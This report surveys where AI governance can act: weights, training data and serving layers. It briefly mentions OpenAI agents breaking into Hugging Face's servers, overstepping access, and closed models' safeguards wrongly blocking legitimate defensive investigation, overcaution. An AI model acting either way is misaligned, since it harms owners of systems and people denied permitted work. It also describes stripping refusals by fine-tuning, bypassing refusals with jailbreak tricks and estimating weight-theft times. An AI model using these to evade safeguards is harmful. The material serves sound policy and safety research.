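# Where to locate governance control over AI systems: model weights, training data or serving infrastructure

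## The parts of an AI system and what it means to control one

AI governance is the laws, standards, company policies and technical safeguards that people use to try to steer how developers build AI systems and how others use them. A licence can cover the file that holds a trained model, a privacy rule can cover the text used to train it, a content filter can run on the servers that answer users, and an export ban can restrict the chips the system runs on. The file, text, servers and chips are all control points, meaning parts of the AI supply chain where a developer, company or government can observe, permit, alter or stop what a system does.

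Guarding a control point costs money and usually prevents some legitimate use, so nobody guards all of them well. Which ones a government or company should guard depends on what the parts of the AI system are, who holds them, and what control is supposed to achieve.

### From raw text to a weights file

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Instella-MoE, a September 2026 model, is a convenient example because its developers published a version of the model from every major stage of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the stages in order.

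Building a model starts with text. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists large web scrapers, crowdsourcing platforms and specialist labelling companies such as Scale AI among the suppliers. The developer filters, mixes and orders the material, and increasingly has other models write some of it. The training data pipeline includes all of this, along with the tasks and feedback that come late in training. Although many parties supply the material, usually only the developer has the finished mixture.

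Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The Instella-MoE team started with random numbers, called the model weights, and adjusted them to improve the model's predictions while training on 7.1 trillion tokens of text. This stage produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. A base model continues a text, whether or not the continuation answers a question. The team then trained on about 100 billion more tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, less than 2 per cent of the pretraining amount. Further training raised the length of text the model can process at once from about 4,000 tokens to about 64,000.

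Post-training covers the later stages, which shape behaviour and skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on example conversations. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil-language model, explains that only the assistant's replies count in this training, so the model learns to write replies rather than predict what users type. Preference tuning then pushes the model towards the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts at a task. The Instella-MoE team ended up with a file of about 16 billion numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a smaller dataset of their own.

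The boundaries between the training stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining", the usual term for the phase in between, has no standard definition. The scoring guidance of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), allows for differences in how developers name and divide the stages. These differences matter when drafting rules. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of models with a 375-billion-parameter flagship, reports that examples of multi-step tool use were introduced well before post-training began, so a rule on "post-training data" would have missed them.

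The data pipeline also depends on model weights, because models generate some of the training data. The K2-Horizon team pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. In the Tamil project, open-weight models, mostly Google's Gemma-4-31B, wrote the assistant replies in the generated training data. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it means that anyone who publishes a model or sells access to one could become a data supplier, even unwillingly.

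### From a question to an answer

A weights file does nothing until someone runs it. Running it is called inference, and it takes a small amount of code and suitable chips. The processing power of those chips, owned or rented, is called compute, and a company that rents out chips in its data centres is a compute provider. When a model is closed, its weights stay with the developer or with hosts the developer has chosen, and everyone else uses the model over a network. The serving infrastructure consists of the servers, accounts, filters, instructions, tool connections and logs between those users and the weights.

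Suppose a graduate student asks a hosted chatbot to find a recent paper on a flu virus and explain what the researchers altered. The service first checks her account, which may contain little more than an email address. A know-your-customer check would add much more, because it requires the provider to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. An input filter, often a smaller model, then scores her question for forbidden subjects and can block it. Next, the serving software joins the question to a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on tone, limits and defaults that she normally never sees. The weights are used only after these steps, when the chips run the combined text through them and produce a reply one token at a time.

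When a student asks for a paper, the weights can produce a tool call, which is a line of text in an agreed format that requests a search, but they cannot run the search themselves. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory, permissions and repeated attempts at a task. It reads the request, runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and runs the weights again. An output filter scans the draft answer before the student sees it, and a log records the exchange.

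With a consumer chatbot, one company often holds everything in that chain except perhaps the chips. Other systems are divided among several organizations. A hospital that builds on another firm's model writes its own system prompt and manages its own accounts, while the developer keeps the weights and a compute provider owns the machines. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the industry by role because a single company can fill several. Google, for example, is a compute provider, a data supplier through YouTube, a model developer and a deployer of applications. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, whoever runs the file decides which layers to keep and can drop the account check, the filters and the log.

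### Three questions that "control" runs together

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, connect this to a new system prompt, days old, that told the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The behaviour originated, at least proximately, in a sentence on the company's servers. Anyone using the chatbot could observe it. And the company could remove the sentence without touching the weights. (Even "originated" needs some care here. The same sentence given to another model might have produced nothing worse than bluntness, so the weights, and the text behind them, had a share in it.)

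Where a behaviour originates, where someone can observe it and where someone can stop it are three separate questions, but writers on AI policy often answer one as if they had answered all three. In the student's case, the virology in the answer comes partly from pretraining text and partly from the paper that the search returned. The chatbot's operator can read the whole exchange in its log, but the data-labelling firm and the chipmaker can see none of it. The operator can block this answer or suspend the student's account. The compute provider can cut off the operator, which would also block every other customer's questions. If the student runs an open-weight model on her own computer, most of the knowledge still has the same origin, but nobody else can observe or stop the exchange.

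Training data is sometimes the best place to look for a problem, but it reveals little about the consequences. Nobel and colleagues cite an investigation by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open training dataset. He could do this because the dataset was public. Someone using an image generator trained on it would have had no practical way to discover the images. Even with access to the dataset, though, nobody could have told who would later misuse the generator.

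### Six tests for a control point

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) proposes four properties that make an input to AI governable and argues that chips have all of them.

Detectability is whether an outsider can tell that a component exists and is in use. A large data centre draws megawatts of power and is visible from orbit, while a 32-gigabyte file on a drive has no comparable outward signs. Excludability is the ability to keep people from using the component. A chip's owner can unplug it, and one person's computation uses up capacity that others could have used. Any number of people can use copies of a file at once, and taking down the original leaves downloaded copies intact, which Sastry and colleagues call the "copy problem". Quantifiability is whether anyone can measure the component meaningfully. An inspector can count chips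 and rate them in operations per second, but the size of a weights file in gigabytes is a poor guide to what the model can do. Concentration of supply is how few suppliers provide the component. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, whereas a popular file can have thousands of equally good sources.

Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on each property:

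| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are the judgements of people making a case for compute and are not based on measurements. The bottom row also combines two very different situations. Developers can exclude almost everyone from weights kept on well-defended servers but no one from weights they have published, so "medium" describes neither case. The "high" for concentration is plausible for making frontier models, which only a few dozen organisations do, but it is a poor guide to who holds copies afterwards. The comparison also omits serving infrastructure, where a closed-model company exercises much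 of its control over its product.

Two more tests cover what the first four miss. One is reversibility, or whether anyone can undo an action taken at a given point of control. A developer, for example, cannot recall a file that strangers have copied. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention matters more when a harm is hard to reverse, and note that a compute provider can revoke access in real time, much as a bank freezes an account. The test also applies to the controller's own mistakes. A provider that suspends an innocent customer can quickly restore the account.

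The sixth and last test is whether acting at a given point changes the harm in question. Locking a fertiliser warehouse prevents a bombing only if the bomber cannot buy fertiliser elsewhere, and deleting one copy of a leaked file achieves nothing while others circulate. A measure that passes this test may still restrict too many legitimate uses, because controls far upstream are blunt. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the ability that produces phishing emails also drafts marketing copy, and that a detailed discussion of virology may help a weapon-maker or a vaccine researcher, depending on who asks and why. They conclude that upstream controls suit harms identifiable without context, such as the production of child sexual abuse material, and that controls close to the user suit harms that depend on context. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that safety is not a property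 of a model at all.

Sastry and colleagues reply that rules on deployment are not enough on their own. Copies of a model, including ones stolen from a closed developer, can run on fairly modest hardware in places no regulator knows about. Some harms are also out of proportion to the use that causes them, since a single answer containing a workable pathogen design could spread anywhere. Much of the disagreement about where to intervene is about how much use a harm requires. An operator watching its logs has time to notice and respond to a harm that takes many uses or sustained use, but watching its own customers does not help if one use is enough and an unwatched copy exists.

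### What "open" and "closed" leave out

An AI model is usually called open if its weights can be downloaded and closed if they can't. In an August 2025 draft hosted by the Institute for Law & AI, Nobel and colleagues object that this describes only one of an AI system's seven components: compute, data, source code, model weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, and the people who do the work. Different parties hold these components, and each can be more or less open regardless of the others.

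Their survey of leading models, as of August 2025, supports this. Alibaba had published Qwen3's weights under a permissive licence, along with the code for running it, but had kept the training data and training code private. Meta had done the same with Llama 4, but under a licence that restricted how people could use the weights. Nvidia had gone further with Nemotron-4 340B by also releasing the training code and part of the data. Anthropic's Claude 4 was listed as private in every column of the survey's table. Yet Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, while Google and OpenAI treat theirs as proprietary. Outsiders could therefore read the system prompts of a "closed" model but could not find out what text several "open" models were trained on.

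The open/closed binary captures one important fact, whether strangers can run and modify the model without asking. But it is nearly useless for the other components, and Nobel and colleagues think it has misled lawmakers. The US telecommunications agency's 2024 report on open models dealt almost entirely with releasing weights. The EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for models whose weights, architecture and information on data use are public. A developer can qualify while keeping the datasets themselves secret.

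Even generous disclosure can leave out parts of an AI system. The Instella-MoE team published its data mixtures along with its weights, but what a dataset contains also depends on the smaller models that filtered it, which outsiders often cannot inspect. Usage logs are even less available. None of the models in the survey had public logs, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, takes no position on them in its definition of open-source AI.

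## Model weights: guarding, publishing and modifying the trained model

Lawmakers and developers pay more attention to the weights than to any other part of an AI system because someone who copies the weights file gets most of what the training run produced and can use it without the developer's help.

### What possession gives

Whoever holds the weights file can run, modify and copy the model without anyone's permission, and can keep it indefinitely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this permanence among the benefits of open models, because a provider can't change or retire a model that users run themselves.

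The weights file does not include the training data. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Someone who has only the weights can therefore alter the model but can't repeat its training with some of the data left out. The file also doesn't include later versions of the model, so a thief would need another break-in to get them.

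Someone who has a model's weights may also lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), TechInformed reports. Its file is about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more AI chips for running it, while the developers of vLLM, a popular serving program, specify at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most holders can't run it. Smaller models need less hardware, and Inkling-Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, fits on a single data-centre chip. People without chips can rent them, so the barrier is mostly money, at least where compute providers ask customers few questions.

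### Guarding the file

A developer that keeps its weights closed still has to use them, so copies sit in the training cluster, on researchers' machines and in every data centre that serves the model to customers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the US research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues analysed how attackers could reach those copies and what would stop them. A summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's security company, puts the number of distinct attack routes at 38.

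An attacker can bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone who can copy the weights, so Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep the copies on a small number of closely watched systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Most staff need only the model's answers, so a developer can give them an interface that returns text. It can also require a second person's approval for any action involving the weights.

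Encryption protects the weights from anyone without the key while they are stored or moving between data centres. It protects them much less while the model is running, because the chip has to compute with the unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing narrows this gap by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach a sealed area of the processor and releasing the key only to software the developer has approved. A data centre administrator can then run the machine without being able to read the weights.

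The last barrier to theft is the connection to the outside world. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a file of about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a link of one gigabit per second, a thief needs about 2.2 hours to copy it and could finish overnight. At one megabit per second, the same copy takes about 93 days, and the thief has to go undetected throughout.

Developers can work within such a limit because answers are small. If a token takes up four bytes and the model writes fifty tokens a second, one user's answer needs only 1,600 bits per second, and a one-megabit link carries about 600 answers at once. But a popular service has far more users and needs many links, and a thief who could use a hundred of them would finish copying the weights within a day. A small model can be stolen quickly even through a single one-megabit link, which would carry the 32-gigabyte Instella-MoE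 file in about three days. Traffic limits therefore protect large models much better than small ones, and they don't prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Nevo and colleagues combined measures like these into five security levels. They defined each level by the attacker it should probably defeat, and they gave each attacker a rough size:

| Level | Attacker the defences should probably defeat | Rough scale of the attack |
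|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state agency on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

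The scale is useful mainly because it specifies which attackers a developer is secure against. A company can be well protected from extortionists and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic, which has its own scale, announced in May 2025 that it had adopted stricter protection for its weights, including limits on outbound traffic. It aimed that standard at criminal groups and other non-state attackers and excluded the most sophisticated state attackers, so it was not claiming anything like SL5. Outsiders cannot easily check a claim at any level, because a developer that published its defences in detail would help attackers.

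### Publishing the file

A developer that intends to publish its model's weights controls them only until release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

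Moonshot had left a similar gap a month earlier, when it opened Kimi K3 to users over a network on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's skill at cyberattacks. Their joint assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot then published the weights.

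Such a delay gives evaluators time to examine the model, but nobody has to act on what they find. A delay also doesn't show that the developer is testing the model. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of an analysis by research firm RedMonk, the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown overall, while the reasons for it have shifted from safety review towards commercial judgement.

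After releasing the weights, a developer can't withdraw the model, because other people hold copies. It also can't ban users, watch for misuse or add a filter when someone discovers a new way to misuse the model. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. AISI calls the resulting risk persistent and irreversible when a model has dangerous capabilities.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example of the oversight developers lose when they publish model weights. Anthropic discovered that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do so partly because the conversations ran through its own systems, which would not have been the case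 with a downloaded model.

A licence replaces very little of the control a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. Kimi K3's licence allows use, modification and distribution, and it requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such terms can bring in revenue from companies that want to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations, but a criminal group has no reason to follow them.

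### Safeguards in other people's hands

Published model weights don't include the filters that a hosted service applies, so an open-weight model has only the safeguards it learned in post-training, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

A model's refusals can be uneven even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model, which Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when evaluators added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit with no malicious purpose stated. GLM-5.2 apparently reacts more to how a request sounds than to what the work could do. Part of the difficulty is inherent to cybersecurity, because a defender testing her own network asks for much the same things as an intruder. GLM-5.2 also answered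 sensitive biological questions more often than the US models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

In AISI's tests of recent open-weight models, refusals barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese developer, occasionally declined a task, but the testers got past these refusals with little effort.

CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because its evaluators used only prompts. A person who has the weights can also modify them. Refusal is a thin layer of behaviour over knowledge that the model acquired mostly in pretraining, and a modest amount of further training can change the behaviour while leaving the knowledge intact. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

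Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined several of these attempts and concluded that even testing such a safeguard is very difficult, and that tests can easily make it look more durable than it is. Testing is difficult because the defender chooses the safeguard before the attacker chooses how to modify the model, so a safeguard that withstands every kind of retraining its developers thought of may still fail against another kind.

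Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) set out 16 open technical challenges for the safety of open-weight models, from training data and training methods to evaluation, deployment and the monitoring of models after release. The breadth of the list suggests that nobody expects a single lasting safeguard to be enough. Developers can, for example, filter dangerous material out of the training data so that users who remove a model's safeguards gain less. Evaluators can also deliberately weaken the safeguards before testing a model, to better estimate what a determined user will end up with. Such a test is useful only before publication, and CAISI did not run one on GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public.

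### How long exclusive possession lasts

Guarding a model keeps a capability out of general circulation only until another developer publishes something comparable. Several groups have measured that delay.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch measures capability with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged eight index points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

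AISI tested only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier.

CAISI compares models across cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, as if the models were students taking an exam. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old. GLM-5.2 performed like a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old one on cyber.

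More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a cyber version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
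|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
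| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread comes from how catching up is defined. Epoch's researchers recalculated their index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the comparisons. This generous rule gave a lag of four months, which rose to six when they required the open model to have the higher score.

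The choice of test matters more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, whereas CAISI estimated eight. V4 Pro got 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 91. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro got 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 got 60. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares public and private test results more widely, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

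Epoch thinks it plausible that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests instead that open models sometimes generalise less well than their scores imply. Clark is not a neutral observer, since Anthropic sells access to closed models. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible cause, since a model trained on a rival's outputs might pick up some of its skills and miss others. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

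A more innocent possible explanation is a badly configured host, which can make a model look worse than it is. People who run private tests often rent an open model from a third-party host to keep their questions secret from its developer. Bad configuration probably explains little of CAISI's result, because its evaluators ran the DeepSeek weights on servers they controlled and first reproduced the developer's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

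The subject and length of the task also matter. AISI found a larger lag on the long simulated attack than on the short tasks, although it treats the long test as weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests. GLM-5.2 followed the same path as Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing during the long task, but the results don't show which.

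A lag in months can also hide how large the gap is. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24. But it did not achieve the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, on any of the test's 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading US models achieved it on 20 on average. Arbitrary code execution lets an attacker run any program on the target. AISI had observed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability in its testing in April 2026, with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict how soon open models will repeat those jumps. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

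The estimates also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI's range came down from six to ten months in 2025, while Epoch's general figure rose slightly, from three months to four. All of them compare released models, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best ones, so the lag behind the leading companies' internal models may be longer.

The wait is even longer for somebody who wants to run a model privately. On a general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below it. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

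### How widely people use open models

The best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models there in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. RedMonk, citing the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports that Chinese models' share of business tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026.

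Price explains much of this. At advertised rates, one of AISI's long attack simulations cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Shares of revenue therefore differ greatly from shares of volume. The Linux Foundation estimates that closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

Large customers of closed models often buy directly from the developer rather than through OpenRouter, which makes open models look more dominant in its figures than they are. The figures also leave out companies and criminals running downloaded weights on their own machines, which is the use that matters most for governance. Mozilla advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

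### What a few months are worth

The case for treating custody of the weights as decisive is that other controls depend on it. A closed developer's account checks, filters and logs work only while nobody else has the weights. A thief gets the best model immediately, without the serving safeguards, and avoids the months of work and the training costs that a rival would face. Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, told VentureBeat that he worried more about what models would soon be able to do than about what they could already do. Since then, closed models have become able to write complete exploits for a major browser's engine, which gives his worry some support.

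Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that one company's security does not restrict what other companies release. Once Z.ai or Moonshot has published a comparable model, keeping the original secret no longer limits misuse at that level of capability. Rivals can also learn without obtaining the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design know-how behind better models, which it judges harder to protect than weights, but not impossible to protect. A person can pass on some of these insights in a brief conversation or pick them up from a glimpse of a screen, so the rate limit that delays a terabyte transfer for 93 days does not stop them from leaking.

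Keeping models closed also hinders defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, Hugging Face's staff asked closed models to help investigate. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to open-weight models. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to their attackers' and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest because they sell chips or cloud services on which people run such models, but the Hugging Face incident does support their argument. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic named Papadatos, who replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a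 week but a hospital cannot.

How much guarding model weights achieves depends on the attacker. A foreign government that wants today's best model has to steal it, so good security matters a great deal. A criminal who can make do with a model several months behind the best only has to wait for an openly released one, so security gives everyone else a few months to prepare. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for cyber defenders who already have access to the strongest closed systems.

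Defenders have to use that time, however, and for some capabilities it has already run out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes an October 2026 test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can now download a model that does this, and no developer can withdraw it, so Firefox's developers have to get fixes to users faster.

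Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes to make the delay deliberate. US developers would be protected from antitrust law so they could cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal would give American users an alternative to Chinese models and give evaluators a fixed role before each release. It also depends heavily on accurate evaluations, because a model that passes by mistake stays public.

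## What training data does to a model: the experiments

People who download a model can remove its filters and, with some fine-tuning, its refusals, but they can't switch on a capability the model never had. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives this as the reason safeguards applied before the weights exist are unusually durable. If the argument holds, a developer determines much of an open model's safety when it chooses the training text.

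Researchers have tested how training data affects a model by training models that differ only in their data. The results depend a good deal on whether the developer is trying to control what a model knows or how it tends to behave.

### Removing biology from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test on factual knowledge. They wanted a model with ordinary knowledge of the world but without the parts of biology most closely related to biological weapons.

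Their filter had two stages, because examining hundreds of millions of documents closely would have taken too much computation. A language model listed telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, and a text search then looked for those terms in every training document. About 92 per cent passed and went straight into the training set. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which judged whether a document dealt with the unwanted material or only shared some of its vocabulary. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the main model.

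For pretraining, the team used only the cruder stage, the text search, and discarded everything it flagged. This removed 8.42 per cent of all documents, including plenty of harmless biology. They used the classifier only in the last phase of training, which covered 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. In that phase, a "strong" filter discarded everything flagged (9.36 per cent), while a "weak" filter used the classifier to keep some flagged documents and discarded 4.96 per cent.

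O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The control model had the same design, but its training data was unfiltered. They also tried circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a harmful subject comes up. This let them compare a model that had never learned the harmful material with one that had learned it and been trained to suppress it.

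The tests used harmless questions on neighbouring subjects, such as which viral vectors carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The questions came from the WMDP-Bio benchmark, on which a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never saw the options side by side.

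On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the circuit-broken ones. So as long as nobody changed the weights, filtering worked about as well as the best post-training method. The team saw no drop in general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

Filtering outperformed the post-training methods once the team attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on 305 million tokens about the removed topics. The attack took roughly 10,000 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the whole attack, which made filtering more than ten times as resistant as the post-training methods. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit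 breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

This result is strong for the field but modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can cheaply run a few thousand more. They are more hopeful that a scarcity of good text will hinder attackers. The WMDP paper reports spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. How much of it an attacker would need is an open question.

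### When someone supplies the missing facts

A model that never learned a fact in training can still understand it when given a text that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, even though filtering had removed the facts from what they knew.

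Circuit breaking worked better here because it interferes with the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Adding it to a filtered model gave the best protection across most attacks, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, the user could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring when the hard part is making sense of twenty papers, which a capable model can do. A harness with a search tool routinely supplies papers, so the limit applies to much ordinary use.

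For a closed model, the same limit can be useful. A developer could leave sensitive biology out of the training data and keep it in a separate database that the serving software opens only to vetted researchers. The model could then work with the material only when those researchers use it. An open-weight developer can't do this, because its users decide what to connect to the model.

### Finer filters and larger models

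Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, which wastes less good text than discarding a whole document because of a few sentences. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

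They measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model with token filtering, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation they had used to train that model. With document filtering, it would need about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

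In the same experiments, however, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover the medical knowledge, relative to the computation spent on pretraining. Filtering weakened more slowly with model size than unlearning, a family of methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing the unlearning method, but undoing document filtering took only one and a half times as much. The latter figure is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered by document, so the benefit probably depends on the subject and on the method used for comparison.

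Instead of only withholding unwanted text, a developer can train a model to be worse at predicting it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, interleaved steps of this kind with ordinary pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. The method also made the models somewhat worse on the text the developer wanted to keep, though this trade-off improved with model size. O'Brien and colleagues instead added false biology to their training data, hoping to confuse the model, but its score on the real questions often went up.

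All of these models are small. The largest have 6.9 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as K2-Horizon's flagship. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite one finding from a commercial model, that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They suggest that the details of the filter may matter, but they can't make a precise comparison because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it.

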